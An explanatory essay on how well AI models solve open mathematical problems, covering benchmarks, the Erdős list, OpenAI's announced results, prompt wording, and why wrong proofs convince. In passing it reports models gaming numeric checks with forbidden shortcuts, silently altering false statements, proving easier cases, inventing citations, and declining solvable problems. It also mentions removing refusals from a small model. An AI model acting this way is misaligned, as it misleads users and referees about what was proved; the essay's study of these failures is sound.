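Experts did check the answers in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set ten questions at a time from their own research. They had already solved the questions but had not published the solutions, so a model could not look them up. The questions were open to everyone else, but each was known to have a proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom add that the proofs were short. A casual user who picks an open problem from a list can't be sure that it has a proof.

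In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted all ten problems in the first batch. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the answers had a high chance of being correct. The company at first thought its answer to problem 2 was also likely correct, but withdrew that judgement after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

People helped the model solve five out of ten problems, so that figure is not a success rate for plain prompts. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was also still being trained. According to James Lee, the researcher who ran the trial, it solved two problems early on and at least three more as training continued.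 The same prompt can evidently become more likely to work within days.

The organisers ran the second batch themselves, so the company had no influence over what to submit. They tested GPT-5.5 Pro in ChatGPT and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and manage its work. Thirty expert referees read the 39 submissions without knowing which system had produced them. At least one of the four systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, but a user with only one system would probably have solved fewer.

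The referees assessed more than correctness, and Jenne and colleagues report that several solutions credited earlier work so poorly that the same text from a human would have counted as plagiarism. For three problems, however, a system found an argument that differed from the mathematician's own. An amateur could therefore receive a correct proof, even a new one, and still be unable to publish it without finding out whose ideas it used.

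In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) used computer programs instead of referees to check answers. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, contains 113 problems, ten of which people have already solved. Every answer has to be a definite object, such as a formula or an arrangement of points, that a program can test. One problem is to find an exact formula for a number that begins 1.77425 and comes up in a calculation about spinors, mathematical objects that physicists use to describe particles such as electrons. The problem's source gave the number only as an integral. GPT-5.4 Pro found a short formula that agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

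The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5 per cent. Seven of these were among the ten with known solutions, so it solved six of the 103 open problems, or about 6 per cent. Specialists confirmed all six solutions. Most of the nine models tested scored under 10 per cent on the full set, and six solved no open problems. Nearly every result comes from a single attempt.

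The same model also gave 16 answers that matched the required number but broke the rules, which forbade, for example, pasting in the decimal value or calculating the integral numerically instead of finding an exact formula. If Wang and colleagues had checked only whether the numbers agreed, the model's score would have more than doubled. A casual user who asked for a formula and tested it on a calculator could easily accept such an answer.

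HorizonMath was harder than OpenConjecture in at least two ways. Its problems came from published research in which people had usually got as far as they could, and its answers had to pass a check by something other than another copy of the model. The gap between 6 and 41 per cent probably comes more from these differences than from the models, and it makes any single figure for "open problems" nearly meaningless.

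### Are Erdős problems unusually favourable?

The same difficulty affects the Erdős problems, the list that amateurs have used most. Google DeepMind tried its Gemini models on them twice in early 2026, and both results are now mainly of historical interest. Quanta Magazine reports that in January a DeepMind team described a search through 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős problems website. The models solved four of them, or 0.6 per cent, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. About two-thirds of the answers were therefore old, and anyone who trusted the website would have mistaken them for discoveries.

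A second DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. That is 2.5 per cent, but the count was generous. The 353 were statements in a form that Lean can check, including separate parts and variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine back to seven problems on the website and judged that the agent had unambiguously settled four of them. Whether it had settled one of the other three depended on what Erdős had meant by "density".

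The list probably suits AI because most of its problems are in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) or graph theory, where language models have been more successful than in other fields. Bloom's editing probably helps too. Erdős posed the problems, sometimes ambiguously, in letters and more than 1,000 papers, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

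Many of the problems were also easy, or at least neglected. Bloom writes that mathematicians had forgotten many of the ones AI solved until his website revived them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Human users were making progress on the list as well. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before it became popular to try AI on the list, 111 problems moved from open to solved, although some of those solutions were years old. For these reasons Bloom had criticised the use of the full list as a benchmark.

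One exception is Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and many specialists had worked on it. Another exception is the problem that Price put to ChatGPT in April, which people had tried and failed to solve. Before May, according to Quanta Magazine, most new results on the list had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. This surprised Bloom, because several companies with better models were working on the same problems. Perhaps far more hobbyists were trying, or the companies kept quiet about small successes.

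To measure what AI could do with the harder problems, Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. The other four, including Claude Fable 5, solved none. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000, including the failed attempts.

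With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the three additional problems was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has n members, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no fraction works, however small. Its cheapest successful attempt at the problem cost $405, which was too much to count towards the official score.

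These scores may understate what a casual user could get, because the models had to write every solution in Lean. For the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary written proof ran to 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it needed a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A model could find a correct argument but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version. A user who accepted a written proof would avoid that expense, but would need someone to check it.

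The success rate on the list may not rise as models improve, because each time AI solves a neglected problem, the average difficulty of the remaining problems goes up. Someone who picks a random open problem from the website today is choosing from those that earlier models and their users failed to solve.

### OpenAI's ten and 372 results

AI companies have produced the most impressive results, but until October they revealed little about their failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (1 August 2026) describes results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. For instance, an internal version of Astra solved three more Erdős problems and disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that a certain kind of algebra built from a group determines that group.

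OpenAI called these "a selection of ten results" and did not say how many problems it had tried. It estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI, took this as an upper limit for each problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how often it had spent that much without solving a problem. OpenAI did not claim in the announcement that the results came from plain prompts.

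A plain prompt may have been enough for some of Astra's ten results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the public Claude Fable reproduced roughly half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt, without internet access. Alpöge was speaking about a competitor's results. More importantly, an AI model had just solved these problems, so they were much more likely to be solvable by AI than open problems in general. Claude's success with roughly half of them is weak evidence of how it would do on the problems that OpenAI tried and left out.

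On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000 and reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, one for each result. Konstantin Kakaes later gave the total as 377, perhaps because the collection had grown. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't give the number of results or problems, and refers readers to an online repository for such statistics. According to the announcement, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

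Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Dent (2026) writes "most" rather than "almost all" in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Either way, this was a large change from September, when OpenAI used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing on one problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

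The 372 results from 4,000 problems amount to a success rate of 9.3 per cent, but not every result was a complete solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6 per cent of the problems. If the model had several tries at each problem, the rate per request would be lower. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent, presumably for a different set of problems.

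The answers seem to have held up fairly well. Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October, though mathematicians had had only four days to check the results. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Only 21 per cent of all the results were counterexamples, compared with 56 per cent of the answers in OpenConjecture, so loosely worded conjectures probably account for much less of this collection.

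An ordinary user could not have repeated the exercise in October, because OpenAI had not released the model. Leech and colleagues guess that each result cost $100 to $1,000, which some hobbyists could afford. They also found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how casual the prompts for the other 362 were.

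## Why can so little instruction be enough, and does the wording matter?

A short prompt can be enough because the model now does most of what experts used to spell out in their instructions. It chooses methods, searches the literature, tries many ideas and checks its own drafts. Politeness or rudeness makes little difference to the result, but a careless statement of the problem can spoil the answer. Telling the model that the problem can be solved may help a lot, though it is still unclear whether encouragement helps in itself or only because it makes the model run for longer.

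### How a short request turns into long work

Developers prepare a model for this kind of work before anyone types a prompt. Through reinforcement learning, they give it many problems whose answers a program can check, let it try each one repeatedly, and adjust it so that whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution. If testing small cases or rechecking doubtful steps tends to produce correct answers, the model will do these things more often, even when a user hasn't asked for them. In February 2026, OpenAI was training a model to "think continuously for many hours" and still be rigorous.

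A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Rybin, in *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search*, calculates that a model writing at a typical 50 tokens a second produces 30,000 tokens in ten minutes. At that speed, GPT-5.4 Pro would have produced about 240,000 tokens in the 80 minutes it spent on Liam Price's problem, roughly the length of two novels. The true figure may be higher, because Pro models can follow several lines of thought at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes the Pro version of the next model as the same model with extra computation running in parallel.

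Game-playing programs offered an early sign of how much this thinking time helps. A 2026 lecture for Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go at a superhuman level when it could search ahead before each move, but not without that search.

Longer thinking can replace some of an expert's help. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a paper about gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper proved that progress slows in an orderly way if the steps are no longer than 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. Bubeck asked in two sentences for a better limit. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L after 17 and a half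 minutes. The best possible limit is 1.75/L, which human researchers had reached in a later version of the paper. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, derived 1.75/L from the question alone, without the paper.

Another case in the same collection shows the kind of help that models still needed that year. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were none of interest. He started again with an easier version of the equation, in flat space, which the model solved. He then repeated his original question word for word, and the model answered correctly. Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up had mattered. It probably had, but the successful attempt also ran for 18 minutes instead of five, and he does not report asking the hard question again without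 the warm-up.

Tools and subagents take over other parts of the expert's job. A model that can run programs can test an idea on small cases before trying to prove it, and one copy can check what another proposes, as happened in Jarred Sumner's sessions. During the First Proof trial in February, OpenAI staff did some of this by hand, such as passing drafts to ChatGPT for checking. A week later, the company added prompts meant to imitate those interventions. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI had tested these prompts on only one of the proofs.

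Stronger models are also better at deciding what to attempt. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) compares six models on ten shared questions. One question asked for a proof or refutation of a proposed formula for the behaviour of certain polynomials that describe knots. GPT-6 Astra looked for counterexamples and found them. Two weaker models, Qwen and Kimi, wrote programs to calculate the polynomials but stopped without a proof or a counterexample. A supervisor might once have advised a student to try disproving the formula, but Astra did so without that advice.

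By spring 2026, even an expert might have nothing to add. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had ChatGPT 5.5 Pro improve a bound in number theory in under two hours. He says in The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* that his mathematical contribution was zero and that he "didn't even do anything clever with the prompts".

Detailed instructions may even make results worse. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A minimal agent, which gives the model simple tools and lets it decide how to use them, resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, a system that runs an elaborate evolutionary search. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of that lead.

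The software around a model can matter more than anything the user types. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like video games, OpenAI found that the test software was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of the model's apparent confusion to such settings. A user unaware of them might have blamed the prompt.

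### Problems that were easier than their reputation

Little instruction can be enough partly because some famous problems don't need a new theory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The problem then stays open, which reinforces the reputation. He expects language models to go on finding easy solutions to "supposedly 'hard' problems".

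Sutherland was talking about the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians proposed independently in the 1970s. It concerns graphs with no bridge, meaning no line whose removal would cut off one part of the graph from another. The conjecture is that every such graph has a collection of loops that together run along each line exactly twice. The edges of a cube form such a graph, and the outlines of the six faces work as the loops because every edge borders two faces. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but not the full conjecture.

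GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof in July 2026, and OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* presents it in less than three pages. Earlier work had shown that it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which three lines meet at every point. A theorem from the 1970s lets one label each line with a three-digit string of 0s and 1s, never 000, so that the labels at every point have an even number of 1s in each digit position. Three lines that meet might have the labels 001, 010 and 011.

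The proof replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ in exactly the positions where the label has a 1. In the example, the pairs could be {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}. Each string in these pairs appears twice. If this is true at every point, the lines whose pairs include a given string form loops, and each line lies on exactly two loops because it has two strings. However, a line may need different pairs at its two ends. A short argument from linear algebra shows that one can always choose the pairs so that each line's pair works at both ends.

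Thomas Bloom of the Erdős website thought somebody could have found the proof in the 1980s. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he imagines a mathematician trying the natural labelling, seeing the algebra fail and thinking "guess it can't be done this easily". A model keeps trying small variations. Bloom also traced the main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger and assumed the model had drawn on it, though OpenAI's paper does not cite it. He expects more such successes, but probably for only a small proportion of open problems, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

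This helps explain why a casual user who doesn't know a problem's reputation can succeed where specialists have not. But the model was trained on text that describes that reputation, and OpenAI's prompt seems designed to counter its effect.

### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* gives the full prompt, which runs to roughly 700 words. Telling the AI not to give up is only part of it, though Scientific American joked that this was all it took.

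The prompt begins by stating the problem carefully. It defines a graph, a bridge, a cycle and a double cover, and settles small details, for example that two parallel lines count as a loop and that a graph may be in several pieces. This prevents the model from proving something slightly different or finding a trivial counterexample in the definitions.

The model must then assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists". The Decoder interprets this as a way to rule out the most likely honest answer, that the conjecture is open. For the same reason, the model may not search the web for a solution or to find out whether the problem is open, though it may look up standard theorems.

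The prompt then lists what does not count, including proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to some size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. Without this list, a model could easily stop at one of the partial results that mathematicians had been collecting for 50 years.

The longest part covers how to manage agents. The model may run up to 64 at once and should start them on very different approaches. It should not tell most of them which approach is currently favoured, so that they do not all follow the same attractive but incomplete idea. It must keep a register of approaches and mark as blocked any that gets stuck on a missing step as hard as the original problem. Other agents must attack every candidate proof, looking for particular mistakes such as a closed path that uses the same line twice and is therefore not a proper cycle.

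Finally, the prompt includes an instruction to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". Sutherland described most of the text as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". The model finished in under an hour, so at most the instruction kept it from stopping too early.

Despite its length, this is close to a casual prompt, because it contains little guidance on how to prove the conjecture. It does mention "flow formulations", and the labelling in the eventual proof is a kind of flow, but that is one item in a list of about ten general approaches. The mistakes to avoid are more specialised, and a beginner could not have listed them. The prompt also contains contradictory instructions. One is to give the strongest partial result if no proof survives, and another is to give no partial results at all.

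OpenAI published the prompt that worked, but no failed versions or comparison with a one-line request, so readers cannot tell which parts were necessary. Levent Alpöge reported that Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results from a generic prompt, which suggests that many problems do not need such elaborate instructions.

The assumption that a proof exists is also a risky hint. It directs the agents toward proving the conjecture rather than disproving it, and if the conjecture had been false, all 64 would have searched for a proof that could not exist. The same hint would have been wrong for the unit-distance conjecture, which is false.

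### The unit-distance disproof and its reproduction

The unit-distance problem is to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a straight line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed in 1946 that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better for large numbers of points, and conjectured that nothing could do much better. In his grid, the number of pairs among n points grows like n raised to a power that shrinks towards 1 as n increases. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI (2026) found arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that this amount can be 0.014.

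OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software to guide its search. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team simply asked whether Erdős was right. That wording left both answers open, whereas most experts had spent their time trying to prove him right. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The model's construction uses tools from algebraic number theory that specialists in that field already knew well, but applying them to a question about points on a plane took a great deal of patience.

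Soon afterwards, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale to the public. The writer Erik Hoel, who read the transcript, reports in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* that Ma gave hardly any hints. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one.

Hoel concluded that to show a new model can do something new, a company needs to show that its older models cannot do it when given the same chance. Otherwise the success may come from trying many problems until one is solved, from an unusually easy problem, or from better prompting. He compared the new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly, suggesting that all the extra training may have only removed the need to be told that the problem was solvable. He accepted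 that some older version must be too weak to find the disproof under any prompt, but said nobody knows which.

Ma's hints were short, but they contained a lot of information. Telling the model that a disproof exists settles the question that had misled experts for decades and guarantees that the effort is worthwhile. Choosing which idea to develop is another hint if the person choosing already knows the answer. Hoel responds that a program could pursue every idea in turn instead.

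Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, largely agreed about what the older model could do. On the podcast No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that asking GPT-5.5 directly was not enough, but that a general program could have it list strategies and investigate each one. He guessed this would cost between $1,000 and $100,000. The new model found the disproof on a budget he called "dirt cheap", and Rybin puts the cost at under $100. On these rough figures, the new model was at least 10 times cheaper, and possibly more than 1,000 times cheaper. Brown thought the cost of such a result falls by a factor of 10 or 100 with each new release.

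The difference in cost matters for accidental solutions because few people would spend $10,000 on a whim. Later tests have only partly met Hoel's demand for controls. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same budget, and only the newest solved any conjectures. On the easier conjectures in OEIS Open, however, the two newest models were only a few percentage points ahead of the previous generation. Only comparisons like these, between older and newer models, can show whether a new result depends on a new ability or on somebody finally asking.

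### Why encouragement might help

Language models learn from human writing, and almost everything written about a famous open problem describes it as very hard. Most writing about AI from before 2026 also describes systems weaker than today's. When a user asks a model to solve such a problem, a polite refusal or a survey of past failures is therefore a natural continuation. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models became able to solve long-standing problems before their training data could reflect this.

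Two days after Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, John D. Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before it appeared (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. Its answer was out of date because its training data ended before another Claude model solved the problem.

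Goedecke gives simpler examples. Older models asked to count to 100 would count to ten, write an ellipsis and finish with "99, 100". In a test on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that ten disks require 1,023 moves and that writing them all out was "impossible". A language model can easily write out a thousand moves.

Models stop early on research problems too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open and recently solved questions, found that leading agents often gave up on hard problems before their time ran out. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, reports that models tend to pass over the difficult step with a phrase such as "clearly, X holds" while proving the easy parts in detail. They also abandon a plan as soon as it becomes difficult, even if it is sound. Jenne and colleagues guarded against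 this in their second pass by turning off web search and telling the model not to stop because a problem "is labeled open".

But a model that attempts a problem may still fail. Goedecke used a tool to remove refusals from a small Qwen model. The altered model attempted the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and went wrong about halfway through.

### Or does "keep going" just buy more computation?

Each encouraging message also starts another stretch of work, and more work finds more solutions whatever the wording. Four of the solutions in Adamczewski and Bloom's trials cost more than the standard $300. In OEIS Open, a budget of $50 per conjecture was enough to resolve 147 of the 492, and the paper estimates that the best current models would resolve about 216 at $200 each. Both the extra work and the wording played a part in Anthropic's search for new weaknesses in encryption. Willison notes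 that the company spent about $100,000 on tokens, with prompts that included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". That message kept the model running and also directed it away from easy findings.

Another reason anecdotes overstate the effect of encouragement is that a user who keeps sending "keep going" stops when the model succeeds. The last message before a success is therefore always encouraging, even if its wording had no effect.

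Computation, too, is only part of the explanation. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes an AI system that worked on one of the First Proof problems for eight hours without a breakthrough, under instructions that amounted to "try harder". Someone then asked it what kind of problem this was, which led it to consider different levels at which to attack the question, and it had an elementary proof within 15 minutes. This is only one case, and the earlier hours of work may have contributed to the proof. Still, it suggests that prompting a system to change its approach can help more than telling it to keep going.

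The best controlled evidence comes from studies in which researchers discouraged models instead. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. Under an ordinary prompt, most models seldom declined to answer. When warned that a problem might be unsolvable, every model declined far more often and turned down some solvable problems.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, found something similar with mechanics problems. At first, models could label a problem "solved" or "cannot solve". When the researchers replaced the second label with "flawed" and asked models to explain the defect, three of the four models they retested became significantly better at rejecting impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

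So telling a model whether a problem is solvable can affect how soon it gives up, and OpenAI and Ma both used this kind of sentence. But the problems in these studies were much easier than open conjectures, and the studies measured the effect of discouragement. To test encouragement, researchers would give many copies of a model the same open problems and the same number of tokens. Half would receive warm encouragement whenever they stopped, and half would receive only the word "continue". Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Until someone does, the safer explanation for most successes that follow a "keep going" is extra computation, plus some benefit from keeping the model from quitting.

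### Rude, polite and joking prompts

Tone alone has only small effects, and the studies disagree about their direction. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. GPT-4o got 80.8 per cent right when the wording was very polite and 84.8 per cent when it was very rude, a difference of two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models and found the opposite tendency, with very rude prompts doing worse in 27 of 36 comparisons. Few of those differences were statistically significant, and none of the differences for Gemini were.

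Larger tests found even smaller effects. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions, ten times in each tone. Flattering prompts averaged 88.6 per cent and very polite ones 88.5 per cent, while the score for very polite prompts varied by two points between runs. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested models that sort short texts into categories. Ten further personas and polite openings each changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. An instruction about how to handle uncertainty had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 92.3 to 89.3 per cent.

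None of these studies involved open problems or isolated the effect of a joking prompt. GPT-4o's answers in the 570-question test averaged under 300 tokens, so the model had little opportunity to give up early and encouragement could change little.

Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2026), ran the nearest thing to a test of a joking prompt. He showed 14 models the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, without web search. In one version the user wrote, "Help, I think I found a counter example". Seven models confirmed it, five wrongly rejected it, one ran out of space, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information. In the other version, the user said their cat had produced the formula by jumping on the keyboard. Woolf reports that all the models reached similar conclusions but made more jokes.

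The cat evidently did not stop the models from treating the mathematics as a serious problem. But Woolf seems to have asked each model only once per version, so he could not separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation in the responses. More importantly, the formula was already in the prompt, and checking it is far easier than finding it. Even if a joke doesn't make a model worse at checking a formula, it might lead the model to treat a request for a new proof as banter and reply with a few amusing lines.

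### A vague method and a vague question

Sumner and Price both picked problems with exact published statements, so they were vague only about the method. This vagueness did little harm, and it may even have helped by leaving the model free to avoid the standard approach.

A vague statement of the problem is more dangerous, because the model has to guess what the user means. It may solve an easier problem or exploit a loose definition, as some models did with the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues collected. A user who doesn't know the subject may not notice. Someone who asks for "a pattern in the primes" will almost certainly get one, but mathematicians may have known it for centuries.

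Rewording can make even a precise problem harder to solve. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models on a logic puzzle in which the best answer satisfies 23 of 24 conditions. Claude Opus 5 found that answer in 46 of 48 attempts with the conditions stated directly, but in only 13 when the same puzzle was presented as a biology question, and in 38 with a more neutral biological version. GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive to the wording, with 43 successes on the plain puzzle and 31 and 37 on the two biological versions.

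Claude's results differed by 52 percentage points between the two biological descriptions, compared with at most four points between the tones in Dobariya and Kumar's test. The tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison, but a casual user would probably gain more from copying a careful statement of the problem into the prompt than from changing its tone.

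## Why are so many wrong answers convincing?

A wrong answer can convince a casual user because models reproduce the visible features of a proof, such as notation, confident phrasing and references, whether or not the argument works. Many models also agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The best models of autumn 2026 seldom offer a supposed proof of a false statement, but others still do so often, and few casual users know how their model compares.

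### The sceptical view

The opinion essay *A Discovery by Accident?* (2026) makes the sceptical case using a success, OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. It accepts that the disproof is correct, but argues that a language model writes by recombining fragments of its training text, and that nothing in this process represents whether the result is true. According to the essay, a model does the same thing when it writes that George Washington was born on Einstein's birthday as when it joins three techniques from number theory in a combination that happens to be valid, and people only afterwards call the first a hallucination and the second a discovery.

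One objection is that the model's working looked purposeful. The model wrote that an awkward feature of its construction might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and followed that idea to the answer. According to the essay, this coherence reveals little about whether the argument holds, because coherence is a property of the text, which models imitate very well. Human mathematicians also recombine old ideas, but they have a sense of which combinations to distrust.

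In 2025, Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" in *The Einstein AI model*. He argued that developers were training models to be like obedient students, who answer questions well but never ask whether everyone is wrong. A user with a mistaken idea needs to be told so, and a model trained this way is unlikely to do it.

Until recently, writing ten pages that looked like a research proof almost always took years of training, so looking like a proof was some evidence that the author was competent. Now anyone can get such pages from an AI model in minutes. A casual user can still judge whether an answer sounds like mathematics, but sounding like mathematics is what models do best. Even specialists can be slow to notice a flaw. OpenAI at first thought its wrong answer to one of the First Proof problems was probably right.

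### Kinds of wrong answer

*QED* lists seven ways in which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex failed at research-level proofs in early 2026. The agents skipped the hard step, abandoned sound plans, invented references, altered the problem, and checked their own work badly. Each model also had blind spots that others did not share. Some of these failures produce wrong answers, and others explain why the errors go unnoticed.

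The simplest kind of wrong answer is a fluent proof with a false step. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which models are told to prove false statements based on recent mathematics papers. One false statement concerned a game in which pressing a light bulb switches that bulb and all its neighbours. It said that pressing every bulb once is the only way to turn all the lights off if and only if two conditions hold: every bulb has an even number of neighbours, and the number of ways to divide all the bulbs into neighbouring pairs is odd.

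Four bulbs in a ring show that this is false. The only solution is to press all four, but there are two ways to pair them off, an even number. Almost every model found this example. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the problem in only one of its four attempts. In two others it corrected the statement without saying so, and in one it "proved" the false version. A reader checking that proof would have to find the bad step among many good ones, but could refute the claim in a few minutes by trying the ring of four bulbs.

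A proof can also rest on a theorem that does not exist. Another of Dekoninck and colleagues' questions was about networks of one-way arrows with at most four arrows at each point, and asked what fraction of the points one might have to delete to break every loop. The answer is 3/7, but about 90 per cent of attempts gave 2/5. In more than half of its responses, Gemini 3 Flash credited the wrong figure to a 1988 proof by Speckenmeyer, who worked on graphs in the 1980s but had not proved this. When it got the answer right, it credited a 1989 article by Speckenmeyer. Gemini 3 Pro supported its correct answers with a non-existent article with a title much like that of the paper behind the question.

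A user who looked up Speckenmeyer would find a real researcher in roughly the right field, which would make the invention more persuasive. This was not a rare lapse. *QED* reports that, without a separate check on references, a "high percentage" of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave in research-level proofs were faulty. Some named the wrong source, and others cited real papers for statements those papers did not contain.

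Sometimes the mathematics is right but the claim that it is new is wrong. In the best-known case, in October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made partial progress on another 11. As Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post.

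The mistake was calling the problems "unsolved", and checking the proofs would not have exposed it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the solutions were wrong. Weil worked for the company that built the model and still misread a label on a website. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto made a similar mistake two months later, although they knew the website well.

Other answers solve an easier problem than the one the user asked about. According to *QED*, models sometimes add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. One BrokenArXiv statement about convex shapes was meant to hold in every dimension from two up, but it is true in two dimensions and false in three. None of the models identified the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it would "focus on n=2" because the other cases supposedly followed trivially, and most of the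 other models did much the same. Someone who checked only the two-dimensional argument might find nothing wrong with it.

The question can be at fault, as it was when loose wording let trivial counterexamples into OpenConjecture. Specialists can make this mistake too. A group working on inverse problems (working out causes from measurements) asked the QED system for a function that met a list of conditions. It returned one, with a complete proof, in the first round. The specialists then noticed, as a casual user probably would not have, that the function was a degenerate case they had meant to exclude. They tightened the conditions, and the system found a better function.

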